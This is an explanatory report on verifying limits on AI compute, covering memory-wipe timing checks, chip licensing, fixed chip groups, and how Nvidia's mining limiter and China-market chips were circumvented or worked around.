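| Where the data is | Time to fetch it | Fetches in a row within 1 millisecond |
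|---|---|---|
| The same server's memory | About 0.1 microseconds | About 10,000 |
| Another server's memory | 1–2 microseconds | 500–1,000 |
| A very fast solid-state disk | About 3 microseconds | About 330 |

A verifier who could reliably detect a one-microsecond delay would therefore catch the use of either a neighbour's memory or a disk. Response times vary randomly by somewhere between tens and a few hundred nanoseconds when the measuring device is right next to the server and the software bypasses the operating system's usual network handling. Cankaya expects the extra delay to be about ten times this variation. If the device is farther away, switches add more variation.

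So far this is a calculation, and Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used response times to tell one server's memory from another's. The earlier systems he lists mostly distinguish faster from slower memory within one device, using a probe very close to it. The designers of one system for phones preferred to put the probe on the SIM card because response times over the network varied too much.

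Amodo's one-millisecond deadline is meant to stop a machine from recalculating missing data. It is too long to allow this distinction, because a server could fetch an answer from its neighbour hundreds of times within a millisecond. By the speed-of-light limit described earlier, the answer could even come from 150 km away.

Until someone shows that microsecond timing works, inspectors have to rule out helpers another way. They can disconnect the machine from every other computer during the test, or wipe all the connected machines together so that none has spare room. A bandwidth cap is not enough, because the 57,500 answers needed to find a missing gigabyte in Clymer's rack total less than 2 MB, which could arrive in about 18 seconds even at 100 KB per second. The outside link therefore has to be closed to everyone except the verifier during the test.

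### Who keeps the time and guards the room

The verifier must control the clock, since the prover could make its own clock show any time. Cankaya suggests that the taps, which already need accurate clocks, could also send the challenges or time the answers.

Getting the measurements out of the data centre is harder. The taps in Cankaya's design don't attach times to their hashes, because the last digits of a time could carry stolen data. For the same reason, the prover may collect the verifier's outgoing messages and resend them in batches, which removes any signal hidden in their timing. A verifier outside the data centre therefore couldn't time answers to the microsecond. The device would have to check each answer inside the data centre and report only whether it arrived in time. He lists this reporting channel among the parts that still need to be designed.

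The equipment also needs guarding, because he doesn't expect seals alone to stop a determined state. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch the perimeter, the cables of the verifier's equipment, and everyone who enters the data centre. Other sensors would detect radio or sound signals that bypass the taps, and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check seals and a random sample of the other equipment. Guards and inspectors would come from different backgrounds and watch each other.

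Even after an inspection, neither side would trust a chip the other had made. The only parts both sides must be able to examine are simple ones with no computing logic, such as the glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre. Inspectors could take these to a laboratory and put them under a microscope.

### Telling a fault from cheating

A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. If the prover can blame every failure on faulty equipment, random checks lose much of their deterrent effect. But if every failure counts as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

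His plan distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the prover can't produce data that matches a recorded hash, it fails the check outright. If recomputation gives a different output, the cause may be false records, a technical problem or an undeclared task, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the checking computers disagree, in which case no result leaves the building. Before the agreement starts, the two sides would test the system to learn which false alarms are typical. They would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that must end with a finding of error or malice.

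In a memory wipe, the verifier can't ignore even a few wrong answers, because a 1 GB gap in Clymer's rack would make only about three of 57,500 challenges fail. If the filling is random data, the number of wrong bits in an answer helps the verifier tell a hardware error from missing data. A cosmic ray usually changes only one bit of a 256-bit answer. A machine that doesn't have the data can only guess, and will get about half the bits wrong. It couldn't fake a one-bit error without having nearly all of the right answer.

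This helps less if the machine computes the data that fills its memory, because an early error spreads to every label that depends on it. The prover would then have to refill that part of the memory. A busy switch and a distant helper can both delay answers, so the verifier could repeat the test with new random locations and compare the rate of late answers with the rate measured in advance on honest machines.

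### What each side can keep secret

Wipes reveal almost nothing about the prover's work, so the main threat to secrecy comes from recomputation. In Plan A, only the verifier has to trust the recomputing machine, but that machine handles the prover's model weights and user conversations. The commentator noted that physical isolation might limit leaks to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years, but stealing a 1 MB description of a new algorithm would take just over two hours.

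Cankaya wants at least three separate computers inside the prover's data centre to do the checking. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The computers receive the same data, and a result leaves only if all three agree. The verifier normally learns only which hashes passed. The prover sees a copy of everything that goes out, and recalculates the taps' hashes to check that they contain no hidden message. The prover must not be able to predict which records or memory locations the verifier will pick.

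The verifier's computer could still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong result, because the resulting disagreement would act as a signal. To address this, Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults, beyond which the prover may investigate.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace these computers. They let the prover show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, but they take far more computing than the calculation itself. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. By his sampling figures, 3,000 successful checks give 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false. At 803 seconds each, those checks would take about 28 days on one A100 or under seven hours on 100 A100s, and larger models would take longer.

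### Snapshots instead of wipes

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed keeping evidence of training instead of erasing its results. Firmware on each accelerator would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory that inspectors could read later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of chips.

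Snapshots suit an agreement that allows large training runs under certain rules, because the training can continue without interruption. Frequent wipes suit one that forbids such runs, since they would ruin permitted runs too. Snapshots could also reveal training whose results never left the building, which taps at the boundary might miss. Using both methods on the same machine would require the wipe to leave intact the memory that holds the snapshots. If the snapshots were stored as 32-byte hashes, they would take up very little space, but inspectors would have to check that nothing else was kept there.

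Plan A and Cankaya's plan gather their evidence outside the accelerator, which requires taps, guards and interruptions. Shavit's design needs much less equipment in the data centre, but the verifier has to believe that the firmware kept taking accurate snapshots while the prover had the chip. If the prover could secretly replace the firmware, the snapshots would prove nothing, no matter how many chips the inspectors examined.

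## Expiring licences and fixed groups of chips

Offline licensing and the fixed set, like Shavit's snapshots, rely on chips the prover owns, but they can stop forbidden work as well as reveal it. An expiring licence limits how long a chip can run, and a fixed set limits which other chips it can work with.

Both designs come from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper that Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors published in January 2024 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they had US export controls in mind, and chips with reliable built-in limits might qualify for an exemption. Later that year CNAS (2024), an American think tank, urged the Department of Commerce to define features that would exempt exported chips from new restrictions. *Conditional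 Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes both of RAND's designs as conditions of export, with extra time for features that need years of research.

An export control can work if the seller's government trusts the chips, but an agreement between rivals needs both sides to trust them.

### What a licence contains

A licensing system has three parts: the licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when it has no valid licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version designed to be as simple as possible, which a manufacturer might be able to add to chips already in use by updating their firmware.

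Petrie's licence is a small file with a number of clock cycles, the ID of one particular chip, and a serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The whole system uses three private keys:

| Private key | Who holds it | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing key | The regulator | Licences |
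| Firmware key | The manufacturer | The chip's built-in software |
| Device key | The chip | Reports about the chip's own state |

The public key for checking licences is part of the firmware, so an owner can't replace it without invalidating the manufacturer's signature. The device key allows attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of details such as its firmware version. The manufacturer keeps a list of the chips' public keys so it can tell which chip sent a report.

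### From start-up to expiry

The chip goes through these steps each time it starts:

1. It checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and that the version is not older than a minimum stored on the chip.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory. The chip ID must match, the serial number must be higher than that of any licence already used, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the regulator's signature must be valid.
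3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no calculations.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip's clock ticks. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The chip never needs a network connection. Its owner can send the regulator a list of chip IDs, by email if necessary, and load the licences by hand. The owner can also store several licences in advance so that work doesn't stop when one expires.

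Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an H100, that is about 163 hours, or just under a week. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. A chip may have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

Switching the chip off wipes the meter, so the owner loses whatever was left of the current licence. Keeping the unused part would require permanent memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't. Chips in a large cluster often fail and restart, so owners would need spare licences. They could also save these to use when the regulator stops issuing new ones.

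RAND's version is less strict when a licence expires. It lets the chip keep running at 1 percent of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That would make a single stolen chip nearly worthless, but a company with 100,000 H100s with expired licences would still have the computing power of 1,000 working ones.

### What the hardware must be able to do

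Petrie lists five hardware features and rates the first two as essential for making attacks difficult. The last column combines his reading of Nvidia's H100 product brief with details Ansari takes from RAND's paper.

| Feature | Purpose | Importance | Reported on the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Blocks altered or outdated firmware | High | Yes |
| Permanent memory that is hard for the owner to change | Stores the chip ID and the record of used licences | High | Implied by rollback protection, but free space unknown |
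| Attestation | Shows the regulator the firmware version and the licences used | Medium | Attestation yes, but licence records would be new |
| Several usage meters | Makes false readings easier to detect | Medium | Counters for calculations, data traffic and power |
| Tamper evidence or protection | Reveals or resists physical interference | Medium | None mentioned |

A chip without suitable permanent memory could still use licences by requesting a new one each time it starts. Ansari considers the H100's counters the weakest basis for a limit on someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

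Petrie guessed that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, although he didn't have access to any chip's detailed design. He thought this would probably be simpler than building Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware wouldn't have to detect what the chip was calculating.

A chip would keep running on its original firmware, without a licence, until its owner installed the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips. The owner would then use attestation to show that the chip had raised its minimum firmware version and could no longer load the original firmware.

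### How long a licence should last

Suppose a verifier wants a company to be able to serve users without interruption, but also wants to make it renew its licences before it can finish a large training run. The calculation below assumes that the company trains on all of its chips at once, that the meters are accurate, and that nobody has saved up old licences. Each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the speed MIRI assumed for its draft treaty, or 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> per hour. If *N* chips each have a licence for *h* hours, they can do 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> × *Nh* operations before renewal. To force a renewal before the total reaches *C*, the licence must satisfy

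*h* < *C* / (3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> × *N*).

The table gives this maximum for the draft treaty's upper threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the level at which a now-revoked US executive order required developers to report a training run.

| H100s | Longest licence for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Longest licence for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
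| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours. If a company with 100,000 H100s received a licence for 168 hours per chip, or 16.8 million chip-hours, it would have to renew when the run was about 60 percent complete. A company that used its chips only to answer users' requests would have to renew just as often and could keep operating.

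The same company could reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in under three hours, so weekly licences would be far too long. But very short licences could use up the chip's means of recording them. The safest record of used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses would last almost two years with weekly licences but less than 12 days with licences of 2.8 hours. Short licences also leave little time to repair a broken connection to the regulator. For this reason, Petrie suggests in a later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), that licences should last for days. But in one day, 100,000 H100s could do more than eight times the work that the treaty would allow for a training run.

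A licence measured in clock cycles limits how much work chips do, but not what kind. Running 100,000 H100s for a year uses 876 million chip-hours, enough for 31 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A company could use the whole allowance for inference or for training, and the cycle count would be the same. The verifier can't solve this by licensing fewer hours, because a large inference business needs far more hours than a training run.

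Renewal is more useful as a deadline for other evidence. The verifier could withhold the next licence until network records, recomputation or an inspection had shown what the chips did under the last one. If the evidence pointed to training, the run would stop when the licence ran out, but the company would still have its last checkpoint and could continue later or on undeclared compute.

Saved licences would weaken the deadline. A company that had saved four weekly licences for each of its 100,000 chips could train for 28 days after renewals stopped and reach 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only when attestation shows that the chip has used the old ones.

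The meter could measure something that better indicates the kind of work the chips are doing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list alternatives such as memory traffic, energy and the data sent between chips. A licence for a certain amount of traffic between machines would run out much sooner during ordinary training than during inference. But a company could avoid using up such a licence by choosing training methods that send less data between machines. These methods are also the main problem for fixed groups of chips.

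### Chips that work only with their own group

In a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a group, or pod, and authorises each one to communicate at high speed only with the others. A protected component in the pod, called a root of trust, confirms that the chips and their firmware are the original ones. Chips that detect an unauthorised change, such as an extra chip, should stop working. The pod keeps a slow outside connection for prompts, answers and other permitted data.

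Ansari describes a proposal, from a US government request for comment, to limit communication between a pod (a fixed group of chips) and anything outside it to less than 1 GB per second. At 1 GB per second, exchanging the 1.3 TB of gradients in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example would take about 22 minutes, compared with ten seconds of calculation. The limit would therefore block ordinary large-scale training, because pods could not combine their gradients quickly enough.

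The limit is much weaker if it applies to each chip rather than to the whole pod. If each of a pod's 72 chips could send 1 GB per second, the pod could exchange the same gradients in 18 seconds. Training would then be less than three times slower, which would hardly enforce a ban.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may connect to. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator can change the cap, so the same chips could work in small groups under an agreement and in larger ones for an approved project. This also adds a way to cheat, since anyone who can forge the regulator's instruction can raise the cap.

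Either version needs a component that can identify which chips are connected. The software that manages a data centre has this information, but the owner controls that software. Individual chips and network switches are easier to secure, but they only detect their immediate neighbours. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting all data that leaves a chip and giving the decryption keys only to the chips in its group. The H100 can already encrypt traffic to its server's main processor, but future chips would probably need extra circuits to encrypt the faster links between accelerators at full speed. Random identity checks could replace the encryption but would be less secure.

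Large data centres replace broken chips regularly, but a fixed set can't accept an ordinary spare. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question. Without replacements, a pod would shrink with every failure, but an insecure replacement procedure could let someone add extra chips.

### How large a group has to be

A pod needs enough memory to hold the model it serves. The table allows three-quarters of the high-bandwidth memory for the weights and the rest for working data. Developers rarely publish the size of the largest commercial models, so the last row is only an illustration.

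| Model | Size of weights | H100s needed | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one byte per weight | 0.67 TB | 12 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two bytes per weight | 1.34 TB | 23 | 13 |
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 17 | 10 |
| Five trillion weights, one byte each | 5 TB | 84 | 48 |

A pod of 16 H100s, the size at which the draft treaty would require a facility to be declared, could serve DeepSeek-R1 only in the more compact form. A current rack of 72 accelerators with 192 GB each has 13.8 TB of high-bandwidth memory, which could hold any of these models, or the 11 TB that DeepSeek-R1 would need for training.

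A pod that can serve a large model can therefore also train one, although slowly. If its chips were as fast as H100s, a pod of 72 would take over five months to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 44 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Newer chips are faster and would take less time. A fixed set of chips can make the largest training runs impractical, but keeping a single pod below the treaty's upper threshold would also require a measure such as a licence or a wipe.

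Low-communication training could also let pods train a model together despite the limit. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, one update for a trillion-weight model is about 27 GB. If a pod calculated for five minutes and then sent its update at 1 GB per second, sending would take 27 seconds and make the run about 9 percent longer. Receiving the other pods' updates would add to this. Clymer's preferred cap of 100 KB per second is 10,000 times lower.

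O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to be most damaging to mechanisms that verify or limit how chips are connected. They think it will be less damaging to licensing, because a chip needs a licence wherever it is and however rarely it communicates. Combining fixed sets with licences would cover more cases, since the fixed set would limit the size of each group and the licence would limit how long it runs.

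### Where the limits could fail

Both designs work only if several assumptions about the chip and its keys are true. The table pairs the main assumptions with the remedies Petrie proposes in his two papers.

| Assumption | Remedy if it is in doubt | Does the remedy need new silicon? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip runs only approved, current firmware | Signature check and a minimum version that can only rise | No, if the chip has rollback protection |
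| The approved firmware has no serious flaw | Outside reviews, rewards for finding bugs, and updates that raise the minimum version | No |
| The signing keys remain secret | Several regulators must sign, with secure storage for each key | No |
| Nobody can reset the record of used licences | One-way fuses, or a new random number in each request | Only if the chip supports neither |
| The meter is accurate | Several meters, with the allowance cancelled if they disagree | Not for existing counters, but probably for tamper-resistant ones |
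| The owner can't alter the circuits | Inspections and tamper-evident packaging, or thousands of separate checks inside the chip | Yes for the internal checks; packaging would come with new chips |

Rollback protection can't help with a flaw in the newest firmware version. If the manufacturer signs firmware that contains a mistake, a chip that never installs the fix can run the flawed version indefinitely. The regulator can refuse to renew the chip's licence, but that may achieve nothing if the flaw lets the chip work without one.

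A stolen licensing key would be worse, because the thief could write valid licences for every chip without physical access to any of them. If each licence needed signatures from, say, two-thirds of the approved regulators, one stolen key wouldn't be enough. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could also replace the compromised key through an update. The manufacturer's own key is at least as sensitive, since anyone who has it can approve firmware with no licence check. Nvidia is subject to American law, so a rival state would have to consider that the American government might obtain such firmware for its own data centres.

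The weakness with the most complete remedy is that the owner can reset the chip's record of used licences. If the chip puts a new random number in each request and accepts only a licence containing that number, an old licence is useless even if the owner restores the chip's memory to an earlier state. This also makes it hard to save up licences. However, the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart, which is a burden for a data centre with no outside connection.

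None of these measures protects firmware against someone who can open the chip and change its circuits. Petrie accepts this, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. His 2025 paper proposes a stronger design for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks spread through the circuits. Each block controls something the chip can't work without, such as an addition or the route that data takes. It starts with no allowance, generates its own random number and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

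One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Petrie hard-wires the licensing authority's public key into the blocks to prevent tampering. Nobody could then replace the key on existing chips if the matching private key were stolen, so he suggests using different keys for different batches. If the authority lost its private keys, the chips would stop working permanently, so he also wants backups of the keys in several places.

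The blocks' random numbers create a secrecy problem because a network tap couldn't distinguish them from encrypted secrets. Petrie estimates that each request sends out about 10 KB of data, or 1 GB per renewal for 100,000 chips. He designed the system mainly to resist a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group. He calls a state openly attacking its own chips the "ambitious" case, but this is an ordinary possibility under an agreement between rivals.

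The fixed set is easier to defeat in one respect, because a cheat might need to compromise only a few devices, whereas avoiding licences means dealing with every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that those few devices could act as a bridge and carry combined gradients between pods that otherwise keep to the limit. Data might also pass through the servers' main processors instead of the restricted links, a route O'Gara and colleagues suggest slowing. Network taps between the pods would be another remedy, and unlike the fixed set, they don't require trust in the chips.

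### The comparison with copy protection

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) compares these mechanisms to digital rights management (DRM), the copy protection on films and games. In both cases, a company sells a device and relies on it to restrict the owner, who has unlimited time to study it in private.

Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for mistakes, and perhaps to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. He doubts that patches would help much, because the people who hold the chips want to keep the flaw. Some protected hardware has a good record, including the security chip in Apple's iPhones. But Rohlf argues that a state trying to escape a limit on AI would invest far more than anyone has spent on breaking into phones.

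Petrie judges a design by how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If one software flaw works on every chip, breaking each additional chip costs almost nothing. If each chip has a unique secret that an attacker must extract in a laboratory, the total cost rises with every chip. Petrie's two designs differ in the same way, since the first depends on one piece of firmware and the second on thousands of circuits in each chip.

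The comparison is a little too pessimistic for an agreement with inspections. Copy protection on a film fails once one person breaks it, because everyone else can share the copy, but a cheat who alters one accelerator gains only that accelerator. Inspectors could also examine chips in a declared data centre, while film studios can't inspect their customers' devices. An earlier CNAS report (2024) proposes starting with licences in firmware, then moving to chips that show visible signs of tampering, which rely on such inspections, and finally to chips that resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary.

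O'Gara and colleagues share some of Rohlf's concerns. They note that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, while with these mechanisms the user may be the attacker. They want strong evidence that the mechanisms are hard to defeat, and recommend several layers of defence and formal proofs for the most important software. Rohlf also points out that a limit is useless if the prover can buy or make equally powerful chips without it.

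### What exists so far

No one has publicly tested either design against a determined attacker. Petrie's papers describe designs but no prototype. The closest commercial product to offline licensing is Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells licences that unlock features of its processors. It shows that a chip can check a licence before allowing a function, but Intel's customers have much less reason to break the check than a state would.

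Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the bandwidth limit they tested to RAND's fixed set. Their A100s had no built-in rule about which chips they could work with, so the test supports limiting traffic more than it supports relying on a chip to enforce the limit. In April 2026, Ansari still classed limits built into the chips as speculative, but thought limiting cluster size through outside infrastructure was feasible in the near term.

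Ansari considers licensing built on security features that manufacturers already sell a near-term prospect, but says that licensing able to resist a state with physical access to the chips needs more research. One estimate in the same review is that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that chips with these mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies had begun in October 2026, the chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. Manufacturers would keep selling chips without the mechanisms in the meantime, so O'Gara and colleagues prefer designs that can be added to existing hardware.

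## Two usage limits that Nvidia built into chips it sold

Nvidia has sold two kinds of chip with a built-in limit that many buyers wanted to escape. From 2021 it slowed cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and from 2022 it sold Chinese customers versions of its AI accelerators with slower links between chips. Mining software removed the mining limit from most cards within 15 months. The limit on link speed stayed in place, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips that had it. Nvidia designed neither limit to withstand a state's attempts to remove it, and no inspectors checked the chips after the sale.

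### A limit that had to recognise mining

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned money by repeating one calculation as fast as they could, usually on graphics cards. Their speed is called the hash rate. By early 2021 they were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded by making its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, less attractive to miners. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver (the software that operates it) would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50 percent. Nvidia also launched a separate line of processors for miners. It later called cards with the limit Lite Hash Rate, or LHR, cards.

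According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an Nvidia spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* agreed that Ethereum was easy to detect, but warned that if miners got around the limit in one driver, they could use that driver on every RTX 3060.

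The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and by 16 March Nvidia itself had released a driver without the limit, as Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* gives Nvidia's explanation that a driver for developers had accidentally included internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver but couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. The handshake didn't block the driver, presumably because it was genuine.

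The same accident could happen to the licensing firmware described earlier. Engineers need versions without the limit for testing, and if the manufacturer signs one by mistake, every chip will accept it.

### How the limit failed in stages

In May 2021 Nvidia put a revised version of the limit on more of its cards. NiceHash, a mining software company, then gradually worked around it. The table gives the mining speed that users could recover, as a share of the card's speed without the limit.

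| Version of the limit | Cards | Speed recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First | RTX 3060, from February 2021 | Full speed in some configurations, March 2021 |
| Second | Most of the RTX 30 series | 70% in August 2021, 100% in May 2022 |
| Third | RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12 GB, from 2022 | 90% soon after May 2022 |

NiceHash announced the full removal of the limit on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that a team at Benchmark.pl verified the claim, and other outlets also tested the software successfully. The 90 percent figure for the third version, in Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, comes from NiceHash itself.

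NiceHash could give the same program to every miner, so removing the limit from one more card cost almost nothing. This makes the limit very weak by Petrie's standard.

The limit did delay the miners. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* noted that Ethereum was about to stop using mining, which it did in September 2022. Owners of cards with the second version could therefore mine at full speed for only about four months, although they had been able to mine at 70 percent of full speed for nine months before that. A delay like this might be useful in a temporary agreement.

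But an agreement would need a much stronger limit, so partial removal would do more damage. The reviewer of Plan A wanted to make training a thousand times slower. If a cheat recovered just 5 percent of a chip's normal speed, training would be only 20 times slower than normal.

Recognising AI training would also be harder than recognising Ethereum mining. All miners had to run the same published calculation, because the network rejected answers produced in any other way. An AI developer can change the number format, the order of the work or the training method and still produce a useful model. Training also shares much of its computation with inference, which the chip would have to leave at full speed. This is a reason to prefer a limit that doesn't depend on what the chip is calculating, such as a licence for a set number of clock cycles.

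In other ways, those enforcing an agreement would have an advantage over Nvidia. Nobody inspected the miners' cards, and miners had little to fear from using NiceHash's software openly. Under an agreement, inspectors could run a test job on randomly chosen accelerators and measure whether the limit slowed it. But a prover could turn the limit back on before the test, so inspectors would have to give no advance notice of when they would test or which chips they would choose.

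### Slower links for the Chinese market

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, announced a licence requirement for selling advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds:

- **Link speed:** the chip could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips, not counting memory.
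- **Calculating speed:** the chip scored at least 4,800 when its speed, in trillions of operations per second, was multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that could do 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second would score exactly 4,800.

The Bureau was worried about supercomputers and military AI, which both need many chips to work together, so a fast chip with slow links is less useful for them. An analyst quoted in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* also said that all the major chip companies had or were developing their own links to support clusters. The link threshold probably also served to keep gaming cards out of the rule, since they calculate quickly but have slower links. When the Bureau later dropped the threshold, it added an exemption for consumer chips.

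The restrictions applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by reducing either speed. It reduced the speed of the links and did not change the speed of AI calculations.

| Accelerator | Link speed | Calculating score | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB per second | About 5,000 | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB per second | About 5,000 | No |
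| H100 | 900 GB per second | About 15,800 | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB per second | About 15,800 | No |

The rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, so a limit that the owner could remove with new software would not have been enough. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to a statement carried by The Express Tribune. The main technical difference from the limit on mining is that the A800 didn't have to detect what it was being used for, because its links were always slow.

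A rival state would still need more than Nvidia's assurance. Measuring the links shows their speed during the test, but not whether the owner could increase it afterwards. To rule that out, inspectors would have to understand how Nvidia had limited the speed and check that nobody could undo the limit.

### Why the link threshold lasted only a year

On 17 October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced that link speed would no longer be a criterion for restricting chips. The threshold for calculating speed stayed, and the A800 and H800 were both above it, so the new rule covered them. The Bureau's reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that some chips below the 2022 thresholds "were still useful for training advanced AI". The rule was to take effect on 17 November (Bureau of Industry and Security,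 2023).

The Bureau also expected manufacturers to try to avoid a limit on total speed by selling several smaller chips instead of one large one. The new rule therefore added a threshold for performance density, which is roughly the calculating score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6. If Nvidia had divided it into three equal chips, each would score about 1,660, well below 4,800, but would still have a density of about 6. The rule requires a licence for chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 5.92, so it would cover all three.

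Nvidia had a strong incentive to design chips that only just complied with the rule. Fortune (2023) reported that the 2022 controls threatened to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The A800 met the letter of the rule but could still train large models, so nobody had to tamper with the chip to get around the policy. States that wrote a hardware limit into an agreement would face the same risk, and they might find it harder than a single government would to correct the limit after a year.

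### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek published the best-documented example of large-scale training on these chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
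| Final adjustments | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

That is about 57 days with all 2,048 chips running. DeepSeek puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, so it is much less than the full cost of developing the model.

DeepSeek-V3's design requires a lot of communication between chips. In many of its layers, the weights are divided into 256 "experts", and each token uses only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The experts are spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so the software has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Without special measures, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculations.

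The engineers dealt with this in several ways:

- **Doing both at once.** A scheduling method called DualPipe lets the chips calculate on one batch of data while they send and receive another.
- **Fewer servers per token.** The model may pick experts from at most four of the eight servers. With a random choice, a token would need 5.3 servers on average.
- **Sending data once.** If a token needs several experts in the same server, its data crosses the network between servers once, and the faster links inside the server pass it on.
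- **Avoiding the most demanding method.** Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations among several chips, which must then exchange data constantly. DeepSeek did without it during training.
- **Reserving part of each chip.** Of the H800's 132 processing units, 20 handled communication instead of calculations.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, connect some of these choices to the H800's slower links. They avoided tensor parallelism because it was inefficient on those links, and gave each server eight fast network cards to compensate. They also halved the data sent to the experts by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

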